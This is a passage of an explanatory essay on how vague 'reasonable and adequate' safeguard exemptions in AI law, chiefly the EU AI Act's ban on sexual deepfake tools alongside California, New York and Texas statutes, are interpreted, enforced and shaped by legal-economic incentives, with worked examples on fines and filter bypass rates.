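# How undefined safety-measure exemptions in AI law are given content and contested

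## What a safety-measure exemption is and where AI law uses one

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Many ordinary image generators could produce such pictures without safeguards, and lawmakers did not want to outlaw image generators, so they limited the ban. A company whose system has some other purpose breaks the law only if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" against it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*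 (2026), an amending law of July 2026, added this limit as Article 5(1a) of the Act.

The Act defines neither "reasonable" nor "adequate", yet large fines can depend on both words. Suppose two companies have equally capable image generators, and a determined user could get either one to undress a colleague in a photograph. If a regulator judges one company's filters adequate and the other's inadequate, only the second company has broken the law, by putting a prohibited product on the market. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

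The preamble to the amending law is slightly more specific than the article. Measures are adequate under the preamble if they match the state of the art (the best measures generally available at the time) and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. This clarifies the standard somewhat, but "sufficiently" is hardly more precise than "adequate".

A safety-measure exemption, such as Article 5(1a), is a provision under which a ban or liability does not apply to a company if its safeguards have a stated quality. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to stop an AI system from producing a given harm. For image generators, the safeguards listed in the preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse.

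### Who has to have the safeguards

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so other law, including criminal law, has to cover them. The safeguards test in Article 5(1a) applies only to providers. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, regardless of how good the provider's filters are. American statutes mostly use "developer" for what EU law calls a provider.

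It also matters whether a law applies to a model or to a system. The model is the trained component, and the system is the product built around it, including its interface, filters and account rules. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Article 5 covers systems, while Article 55 imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier model providers, the companies that develop those models, usually also sell a chatbot or image tool, so both articles apply to them.

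A safety-measure exemption is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A company that runs its generator behind a website can screen every prompt, watch for misuse and quickly repair a faulty filter. It can't do any of this for copies that other people download and run. Those copies keep only the safeguards built into the model, and a skilled user can remove them by retraining it. The European Union took some account of this difference in the preamble, under which what a provider must do about a circumvented safeguard depends partly on how it released the system, with open-source releases as the example.

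### Four legal forms

Legislatures apply words like "adequate" to safeguards in at least four ways, and a provider's position varies considerably among them.

Article 4a of the AI Act is an exception to a ban. EU data protection law generally forbids processing sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, but Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to find and correct bias, "subject to appropriate safeguards". The article's text appears in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. To use the exception, a provider must meet six conditions, including state-of-the-art security, deletion of the data after the correction, and a written record of why other data would not have been adequate. If the safeguards fall short, the general ban applies again.

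Article 5(1a) works the other way round, because it makes missing safeguards an element of the offence, one of the facts that together make up the violation. An authority that wants to fine a provider would ordinarily have to show that the output was foreseeable, that users could reproduce it without significant technical modification, and that the safeguards were not good enough. This is an inference from the clause's structure, because the article has no express rule on who must prove what. A provider still needs evidence of its own. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, can order a company to open its system to inspection and explain it, and a company with no test results would struggle to show that its measures "demonstrably" work. If a system is intended to produce non-consensual images, the ban applies whatever safeguards it has.

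A free-standing duty has no ban behind it, so strictly speaking it is not an exemption. Under Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, providers of the most capable models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers to health, security, fundamental rights or society that arise from the capabilities of such models. The duty uses the same undefined adjective, "adequate", and many of the same institutions will have to interpret it. A provider can breach the duty before anyone has suffered harm, for example by protecting its model's weights badly, even if nobody ever tries to steal them.

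A safe harbour protects from liability anyone who takes specified steps, and it matters only once something has gone wrong. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the main chapter of a statute usually known as TRAIGA, contains one. A court cannot hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovered its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with a recognised risk management framework, such as the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that ignores the NIST profile breaks no law by doing so, but it does not get this protection.

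Suppose testers find that an image generator's filter stops 97 of every 100 attempts to obtain a forbidden picture. Under an exception, the provider must persuade the regulator that 97 is enough. If inadequate safeguards are an element of the offence, the regulator must prove that 97 is too few, and the provider benefits from any doubt. Under a free-standing duty, the figure is at issue even if no real user has ever obtained a forbidden picture. Under a safe harbour like Texas's, the figure hardly matters because the defence depends on whether the company ran a recognised risk programme and found the problem itself.

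The underlying ban can matter as much as the form of the exemption. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing certain sexual deepfakes. The developer or distributor of a general-purpose image generator will almost never have that sole intent, so a Texas court may never consider whether the generator's filters were adequate, which is the deciding issue in the EU.

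### Rules, open-ended standards and technical standards

"Reasonable", "adequate" and "substantially" are open-ended standards, legal norms whose content someone settles only when applying them to a case. The same statutes also contain plenty of rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company can work out in advance whether it exceeds these thresholds, but it has no such way to check the "adequacy of mitigations", the statute's phrase for the quality of safeguards.

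A technical standard, by contrast, is a specification that a standards body writes, such as a test method or a list of controls. In EU law, a technical standard is a harmonised standard if the Commission has requested it from the European standards bodies and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the provider as meeting the matching legal requirement until someone shows otherwise.

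Under Article 55, compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, but only as far as the standard covers the article's obligations. Providers may also sign a code of practice, which is a document of detailed commitments. They may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but signing it creates no presumption. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The provider clearly bears the burden of proof here, and the test is again adequacy.

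### The wordings in late 2026

Six provisions matter most for frontier model providers. Three are Articles 5(1a), 50(2) and 55 of the AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable format. As Jarovsky quotes it, the marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The other three are American: SB 53, TRAIGA and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers frontier models. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other five provisions already apply.

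| Provision | Undefined phrase | Who may interpret it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1a): sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | AI Office or national authorities; Commission, through guidelines; courts | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50(2): marking of AI output | "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" | The same bodies; standards bodies, indirectly | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
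| AI Act, Article 55: systemic risk | "adequate level of cybersecurity protection"; "mitigate" | Commission, through the AI Office; EU Court of Justice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 53 | "adequacy of mitigations" | The developer; courts, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | "adequacy of mitigations" | The developer; a new state office, through regulations; courts | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
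| Texas, TRAIGA | "substantially complies"; "reasonable care" | Attorney General, when deciding whether to sue; courts | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot cure; $40,000 per day if it continues |

For large companies, the ceiling is the higher of the two EU figures. The figures for Article 55 come from Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its ceilings from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

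The California and New York rows share a phrase, but neither statute directly requires a developer's mitigations to be adequate. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it reviews their adequacy before it deploys a model, and each provides for penalties against a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The developer therefore supplies most of the phrase's content. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services may adopt regulations to implement the law, but SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power.

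Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, creates a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but no section of the chapter expressly imposes a duty of reasonable care.

In the EU, the power to interpret Article 5(1a) is more concentrated than it appears in the table. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The main products of nearly every frontier model provider fall into this category. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems.

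Before the AI Office finds a breach, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain what measures it thinks the company should take. The company may offer commitments in response, and the AI Office can make those binding and close the case. It must publish such decisions. The first concrete account of "adequate" safeguards could therefore come from a settlement over a single product, with no judge involved. If the AI Office imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

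Phrases like these get their meaning in five ways. Regulators publish guidance, such as the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, that explains how they intend to read a provision. Companies, officials and outside experts negotiate codes of practice that break a broad duty into specific commitments. Standards bodies write technical standards, and in the EU following them can create a presumption of conformity. Companies write their own safety frameworks, which California and New York can penalise them for departing from. Courts decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough, often years after the company chose them.

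## Why lawmakers leave the bar open and how providers respond

The EU legislature wrote "reasonable and adequate" into Article 5(1a) rather than a number, such as a requirement that an image generator's filters stop 99 of every 100 test attempts. Legal economists' standard explanation for such choices is that working out what a law should require takes effort. A legislature can do that work itself, before anyone acts, or leave it to the companies, officials and judges who later have to apply the law.

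### When a precise rule is worth writing

The Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), worked out when each choice is cheaper. A rule costs more to write, because the lawmaker has to study the problem first. An open-ended standard costs more each time someone has to interpret it, because a company's lawyers, an inspector or a judge must then do the studying. A rule therefore pays if

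extra drafting cost < number of applications × saving per application.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a numerical test for image filters would cost €6 million more to draft than the words "reasonable and adequate", but would save a large company and its regulator €100,000 each time they had to settle what the law required. The test would pay for itself after 60 such cases. Five frontier model providers that each settled the question once would save only €500,000 between them, so the test wouldn't be worth drafting for them. Three thousand small image apps would save €15 million even if each saved just €5,000, which would more than cover the extra drafting cost.

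This comparison counts firms, but counting acts gives a different result. Kaplow's argument depends on how often a law governs conduct, which favours counting acts. The relevant act is a decision that raises the legal question, such as releasing a model, replacing a filter or answering an inspector. Individual pictures don't count, because the company settles the question once for a filter design that handles millions of prompts. If each of the five providers makes 20 such decisions a year, there are 100 applications, and the rule saves €10 million in its first year. But if new attacks force the lawmaker to redraft the test every six months, each version gets only 50 applications and saves €5 million, which is less than it cost. The small number of frontier providers is therefore a weak argument for an open-ended standard, and the speed at which a rule would go out of date is a better one.

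The applications also have to resemble one another. A test designed for an image generator behind a website is little use for an open-weight video model, so a lawmaker who wants to cover both has to design two tests.

Court rulings complicate the calculation because they make an open-ended standard slightly more like a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats precedent as part of how legal commands evolve. Once a court has decided that a certain filter was inadequate, the next company can read the judgment instead of starting from nothing. But with only a handful of frontier providers, there may be very few judgments.

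A common objection to rules is that they are crude. Kaplow answered by separating how complex a law is from whether it gets its content before or after people act, two questions that people often confuse. A regulator could write a complex, expensive rule by setting separate pass marks in advance for images, video and open-weight models.

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that precise law deters better and makes disputes cheaper to settle, but catches some harmless conduct, misses some harmful conduct and goes out of date. They also argued that it is harder to pass, because a legislature is a large group of negotiators and every added detail gives them something else to disagree about. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can all vote for "adequate" even if they have quite different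 filters in mind.

### Clarity, ease of use and fit

Factors other than cost also matter when choosing the words of a law. The law professor Colin Diver proposed three tests of a good rule in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

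Diver's example was the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. A rule that grounds everyone at 60 is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many healthy pilots and lets some dangerous younger ones keep flying. A rule that bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the aim, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. A third rule uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The tables are objective and perhaps accurate, but hard to use.

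Lawmakers face the same choice with image generators. A ban on generating any nude figure would be transparent, but it would block medical illustration and a good deal of art. A requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards corresponds to the unreasonable-risk version. A schedule of pass marks for each kind of model and each kind of attack would correspond to the tables.

Diver also considered the compromise of keeping the vague word and adding a list of factors. He thought this achieved little if the list left the meaning and weight of each factor open. The list of safeguards in the preamble to the EU's amending law has this weakness, because a provider that implements most of them well still can't tell whether it has done enough.

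However, an open-ended standard can become clear without any change to its text. Diver pointed out that if everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two versions would be equally transparent. He suggested measuring transparency by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the rule's audience and recording how often their answers agreed with each other, how often they matched the rulemaker's, and how long people took. He considered such measures expensive and imperfect, but a regulator could still test the compliance staff of a few AI companies this way before and after publishing guidance, to learn whether the guidance had made any difference.

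Precise wording doesn't guarantee consistent enforcement either. In *The Politics of Legalism*, a study of nursing-home inspection, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found that regulators did not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. They described how trying to make one part of the law more reliable can make the whole body of law less reliable. An inspector with hundreds of detailed requirements can't check them all, so two inspectors may check different ones.

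John Braithwaite extended this into a general theory in *Rules and Principles* (2002). Rules give more certainty when the regulated conduct is simple and stable and doesn't involve large economic interests. When it is complex and changing and the economic interests are large, general principles can give more certainty, because well-advised companies exploit the gaps between precise rules, as they do in tax law. Braithwaite thought the best arrangement for complex fields was a binding principle supported by non-binding rules, with regulators and companies regularly discussing what the principle requires. Article 5(1a) together with Commission guidelines has roughly this form. Frontier AI fits the description of a complex field well, although some questions within it are fairly simple, such as whether a filter blocks a fixed set of test prompts.

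Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied this debate to frontier AI. They recommended that lawmakers begin with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and move towards rules as good practice becomes established. In the meantime, regulators and independent third parties would have to watch developers closely, and governments would have to build expertise urgently. The right mix of principles and rules also varies by subject. Lawmakers can already specify what information developers must report about their models. But Schuett and colleagues argued that requirements for screening training data should stay abstract for now, because researchers don't yet understand the full range of risks a dataset could create.

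One important assumption behind these recommendations is that frontier developers can bear legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. That is reasonable for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but much less so for a small image app, which Article 5(1a) also covers.

The other assumption is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Reviewing a finished safety argument is usually easier than designing the safeguards. But a regulator deciding whether stopping 97% of attempts is enough faces almost the same question as someone drafting a numerical rule, and does so with a fine at stake. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions fail. They also note that American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and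 becoming more principle-based later.

Legislatures have since adopted the open wording more readily than the close oversight. California's SB 53 largely lets developers decide what is adequate, while the AI Office's inspection powers bring the EU closer to the recommendation. According to a 2018 research paper for the UK Government, such arrangements have a drawback, since precise rules are generally thought to limit regulators' discretion more effectively and to make regulators more accountable for results.

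### How an unclear bar changes what providers spend

A company that doesn't know what standard it must meet may take too little care or too much. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, explains both effects. Uncertainty gives a careless company some chance of escaping liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But each extra bit of care also improves the company's chance of avoiding liability altogether, which can lead it to take more care than is best for society.

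A small example shows both effects. All amounts are in millions of euros. The fine is 35, and the provider chooses how much to spend on safeguards. With some probability, an authority checks the provider and imposes the fine if the spending was below the bar. The provider's expected cost is

spending + (chance of enforcement × chance that the bar is above the spending × 35).

In one version, everybody knows that the bar is 10 million. In the other, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 million, so its average is still 10 million. Spending less than 5 million is then useless, because the provider always fails. Above 5 million, each extra million lowers the chance of failing by ten percentage points, reaching zero at 15 million. A provider that spends 10 million fails half the time.

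| Chance of enforcement | Spend 0, either bar | Spend 10, known bar | Spend 5, unknown bar | Spend 10, unknown bar | Spend 15, unknown bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 11.75 | 15 |
| 35% | 12.25 | 10 | 17.25 | 16.13 | 15 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 18.75 | 15 |

Each cell gives the provider's expected total cost. When the bar is unknown, that cost changes linearly between 5 and 15, so no amount in between is cheaper than both 5 and 15.

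At a 10% chance of enforcement, a provider that spends nothing faces expected fines of 0.10 × 35 = 3.5 million. That is its cheapest choice whether or not it knows the bar. At 35%, the expected fines rise to 12.25 million. A provider that knows the bar spends 10 million to meet it, but one that doesn't still spends nothing, because its cheapest alternative costs 15 million. After the first 5 million, each further million would cut its expected fines by about 1.2 million, but those savings would never recover the first 5 million. At 50%, the expected fines are 17.5 million, so the provider spends 10 million if it knows the bar and 15 million if it doesn't.

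More generally, the provider meets the known bar once the chance of enforcement exceeds 10/35, or about 29%. It tries to meet the unknown bar only when that chance exceeds 15/35, or about 43%. Between these two figures, a provider that would have met a known bar does nothing if the bar is unknown. Above 43%, uncertainty about the bar makes the provider spend 50% more.

The example assumes that the provider cares only about its expected costs and isn't especially afraid of large losses. It also assumes that the authority measures spending perfectly, is equally likely to check good and bad providers, and always imposes the same fine. The example leaves out reputation, private lawsuits and orders to withdraw a product, any of which could matter more to a real company than the fine. Describing spending above 10 as "too much" also assumes that 10 is the right amount.

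The result depends heavily on the size of the fine. At a 10% chance of enforcement, meeting the known bar would be worthwhile only if the fine exceeded €100 million, and meeting the unknown one only if it exceeded €150 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that expected the €700 million maximum under Article 5 would meet the known bar once the chance of enforcement passed 1.4%, and would spend the full €15 million under the unknown bar once it passed 2.1%. The largest providers therefore seem more likely to overdo their safeguards than to ignore the law, at least where they expect fines near the maximum. Overdoing them harms users, because an anxious provider may block lawful medical or artistic images. Small providers that face lower fines and expect nobody to check are more likely to ignore the law.

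Calfee and Craswell's general model explains why the form of the penalty matters too. Let x be the amount of risk that a company imposes on others, B(x) the company's benefit from it, and L(x) the expected harm. Society does best at the level x\*, where a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit, so that B′(x\*) = L′(x\*). Let F(x) be the chance that a court will find x too high. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x\* the slope of that payoff is

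[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*).

The company gains by taking more risk than is best if the slope is positive, and by being more careful than is best if it is negative. The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability, and the second reflects how extra care lowers the chance of having to pay.

If a liable company pays only for the harm beyond what the law would have allowed, a company that barely misses the bar pays almost nothing. It therefore gains little from a safety margin, and uncertainty about the bar can only lead it to take too little care.

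Economists had traditionally advised courts to divide the harm by the probability of punishment, so an offender with a one-in-four chance of being caught would pay four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell concluded that this works when companies pay only for the excess harm. When companies pay for all of the harm, the right multiplier is smaller and may be below one.

In the worked example, a fine that grows with the shortfall prevents both extremes of spending. If the authority charges €3.5 million for every million by which the provider falls short, a provider that spends nothing still faces an average fine of €35 million under the unknown bar. At a 35% chance of enforcement, it now spends about €6.8 million instead of nothing, and at 50% it spends about €9.3 million instead of €15 million. A regulator applying a vague term can therefore reduce these distortions by keeping its fines proportionate.

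Companies have their own reasons to want clarity. In a 2017 summary of their work for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov argued that more uncertainty harms firms when authorities are more likely to pursue larger violations. The full paper, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explains that uncertainty raises the risk that a regulator will disapprove, while exceeding the requirement by a wide margin brings no reward. They think this is why large corporations lobby for clearer law and will even accept less favourable rules in exchange. If they are right, frontier model providers may support fairly strict guidance as long as it is precise.

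### Who decides what compliance looks like

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that regulated organisations help shape what compliance comes to mean, in work that began with studies of civil rights law in the early 1990s and led to the book *Working Law* (2016). Edelman thought the deterrence model was often wrong to treat the bar as independent of the companies it governs, even if they can't see where it is.

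When a law bans discrimination but is unclear about what that requires, employers create visible signs of effort, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these measures to one another until they become standard. Regulators and judges also need a way to recognise compliance, so they begin to treat the measures as evidence of it. Eventually an organisation can satisfy the law by having the right procedures, whether or not they reduce discrimination. Edelman called such measures symbolic structures, but accepted that some work. Edelman and colleagues also examined court opinions for signs that judges deferred to these structures.

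Many frontier AI practices could serve as symbolic structures, including published safety frameworks, internal safety committees and reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The EU's wording may encourage the process, because adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, which the companies that must comply largely determine. If they all adopt the same mediocre filter, a regulator will struggle to call it inadequate. The preamble's demand for demonstrable results provides some protection against this.

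A good reply to Edelman's worry is that regulators need the companies' practical knowledge. Schuett and colleagues point out that frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. Companies have also invented important methods, such as OpenAI's work on training models with human feedback. A regulator that ignored this experience could easily require safeguards that don't work. Yet Schuett and colleagues also think competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. They are unsure whether this is a reason to prefer rules, since companies can't be trusted to interpret principles, or to prefer principles, since companies will game the rules.

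Both sides could be right about frontier AI, since the people who know most about safeguards work for the companies that pay for them. But a regulator can adopt the companies' methods for attacking a filter and still decide for itself how many attacks the filter must stop.

### What makes a bar meaningful

A meaningful bar must be verifiable, require more than weak providers already do, keep up with technology, and carry consequences for providers that miss it.

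A bar is checkable if an outsider with suitable access can find out whether a provider has met it, and if two competent outsiders would usually agree. A duty to have a "robust safety culture" is not checkable in this sense, but a maximum bypass rate (a limit on the share of test attempts that get past a safeguard) could be if the law or guidance also fixed how to run the attempts.

One has to look at the worst providers to tell whether a bar is high enough. If every image generator on the market would pass on the day the law took effect, the law would only certify existing practice, as Edelman feared. A demanding bar may require no changes from the best provider, but it should force some others to improve their products or withdraw them.

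A filter that stops every known attack in January may be useless by June. To keep a legal standard for safety measures current, someone needs the authority to revise it and a reason to do so regularly. If the law instead refers to the state of the art, the standard changes without any action by lawmakers, but no faster than the industry's practices improve.

A penalty's effect depends on the chance of enforcement as well as its size. In the worked example, a perfectly clear bar of €10 million, backed by a €35 million fine, had no effect when the chance of enforcement was 10%. Penalties other than fines could also be enough, such as losing access to the EU market or losing the legal protection that comes with following a harmonised standard.

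It is hard for a rule to be both checkable and current, because exact numbers are easy to check but go out of date quickly. Braithwaite's arrangement offers a way around this by putting the general duty in the statute and the numbers in a separate document that officials can revise without a new vote in the legislature. Whoever writes that document then has most of the power over what the duty means.

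## The EU ban on sexual deepfake tools and its safeguards test

The general duty in the ban on sexual deepfake tools already applies, but the guidelines meant to make it specific are still a draft. The European Commission published the draft on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. For now, providers and authorities have to work mainly from Article 5(1a) itself and from recital 12, the paragraph in the amending law's preamble that explains it.

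### From the Grok scandal to Article 5(1a)

The ban grew out of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025, users made large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls and shared them on X. Authorities soon opened investigations into X under EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms.

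Seck and Maier (2026) explained the gap these laws left in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, written for the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. The DSA applies to platforms and search engines, so it could cover Grok as part of X but not a stand-alone nudifier, an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. The AI Act required deepfakes to be labelled, but labelling doesn't stop anyone from making them. The code of practice for general-purpose models let providers of the most capable models decide for themselves whether to treat such images as a risk that needed assessment.

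Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban on sexual deepfake tools to a bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its version already contained an exemption, which Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described as covering systems with "effective safety measures preventing users from creating such images".

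According to Seck and Maier, the Council's version also prohibited only systems whose providers had not put effective safeguards in place, and neither text gave much detail about which measures would be enough. The two institutions therefore seem to have agreed from the start that there should be an exemption, with only its terms left to settle. Their negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May.

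The deal changed the exemption's requirement that safety measures be "effective". On a strict reading, a single successful attack proves that a measure was not effective. The final article instead requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, so a provider can now argue about what anyone could fairly expect from its kind of system.

The final article also separates tools built to make the banned images, which get no exemption, from tools that are merely capable of making them. For the second group, the quality of the safeguards matters only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible, which protects general image generators from liability for freak results. Parliament's summary mentioned only prevention, but the final article also requires safeguards that correct misuse, so a provider's work continues after release.

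Politicians usually call the result a ban on nudifiers. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, was more cautious. She said in an interview that "this is not a strict prohibition" because it depends on a system's intended purpose and on how people use it (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

### The test in order

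The safeguards test applies only if the output is of a forbidden kind. For adults, this means a realistic depiction of an identifiable person's intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A picture can count as realistic even if its setting is absurd, provided the face or body is credible. The ban does not cover cartoons or partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts.

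Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis. Seck and Maier warned in March that the proposed bans would not necessarily cover such pictures, and recital 12 of the European Union's amending law now makes it fairly clear that they are excluded. The law's safeguards test would therefore not have applied to many of the images in the scandal that led to the law.

The ban applies to any system whose provider intends it to make the forbidden material, regardless of its safeguards. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so a company's own marketing can determine whether the ban applies. Tools for making intimate images of consenting people remain lawful in principle. Under Recital 12, their providers should distribute them in a way that allows "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the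 person depicted.

**A reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.** The article lists five features of a system that can make the output foreseeable: its design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. A photo editor that accepts uploaded portraits and can render realistic bodies can obviously be used for nudification, whatever its developers intended.

"Reproducible" is harder to apply, because neither the article nor recital 12 sets a rate. The filter in the earlier example stops 97 of every 100 attempts. If each attempt has the same independent 3% chance of success, a user has about an even chance of getting a forbidden picture in 23 tries and a 95% chance in 100. A persistent user is therefore likely to reproduce an output that is rare per attempt. A provider would prefer to measure the share of attempts that succeed, while an authority would probably prefer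 to measure the share of users who do.

The provider is responsible only for outputs that people can get without significant technical modification of the system. Rewording a prompt, or splitting one request into several innocent-looking ones, doesn't modify the system, so outputs obtained this way count against the provider. Retraining a model to remove its refusals probably is a significant modification.

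Ready-made add-ons are an intermediate case. Someone with technical skill can make a small file that changes an image model's behaviour, and thousands of unskilled users can then install it with a few clicks. The article doesn't specify whether "significant" describes the change to the model or the effort of the person making the change. The original provider isn't responsible for what a popular add-on enables if the word describes the change, but could be if it describes the effort.

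Recital 12 gives "reasonable" and "adequate" safeguards separate meanings. A measure is reasonable if it suits the specific AI system, so an authority can't expect a company to screen uploaded photographs if its users run the software on their own computers.

To be adequate, a safety measure must both match the state of the art and have a demonstrable effect on the output "in each specific case". Because the recital joins these conditions with "and", copying the industry's usual filter is not enough if the filter fails in the provider's own product. On a literal reading, an outdated filter would also be inadequate, even if nobody had yet bypassed it.

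The assessment must also account for known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider can't test its filter only with direct requests for nudity and ignore methods that users already discuss on public forums.

A system also needs safeguards that correct misuse the provider observes or hears about. Companies that keep control of their systems, for instance by offering them through a website, might follow up on misuse and report it, within the limits of privacy law. If someone circumvents the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how the provider released it.

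The article joins prevention and correction with "and", so a provider with an excellent filter but no working complaints channel could still fail the test. It sets no deadline for repairs, so a provider that took six weeks to close a widely known loophole would have to defend the delay as reasonable, with no official figure for comparison.

### Whether "reliably prevent" and "sufficiently reduce" set the same bar

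The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, while the recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. These sound like different requirements, and a provider could meet one without the other.

Suppose an image generator produces a prohibited image in 60 of 100 attempts without safeguards and in 3 of 100 with them. The safeguards reduce the likelihood by 95%, which many people would call sufficient. But a user could still get the image in an afternoon of trying, so few people would say the safeguards reliably prevent it.

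A provider has a decent argument that the two phrases mean the same. People call a car reliable even though it might break down, so "reliably" doesn't mean "always". On this view, the recital explains what "reliably" means. Recital 14 supports this reading. In it, the legislature defends the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because providers of systems with other purposes need only "reasonable and adequate" measures. That defence would be much weaker if the law required filters that never failed.

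An authority can reply that a recital helps to interpret an article but can't lower the requirement the article sets. "Sufficiently" also has to mean sufficient for some purpose, and the most natural one is the article's stated aim of reliable prevention. On that reading, the recital doesn't require a provider's safeguards to be perfect, but the provider can't rely on a large percentage reduction alone.

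This second reading fits both texts better. It gives more weight to the remaining risk to potential victims than to the improvement over an unprotected model. A very permissive model might need a 99.9% reduction, while a model that rarely produced nudity even without safeguards might need much less.

It also means that an authority should judge the safeguards together. If the provider in the example suspends any account after five blocked attempts, the chance that one account gets a forbidden picture falls to about 14%, even though the filter is unchanged. People can open new accounts, so a person's chance would be higher. Still, abuse detection can contribute as much to reliable prevention as a better filter, and recital 12 lists it among the possible safeguards.

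### Three providers under the test

Suppose a nudifier website advertises that it can undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, but first requires the user to tick a box confirming that the person pictured has agreed. The operator might argue that non-consensual images are not the site's intended purpose because its terms forbid them.

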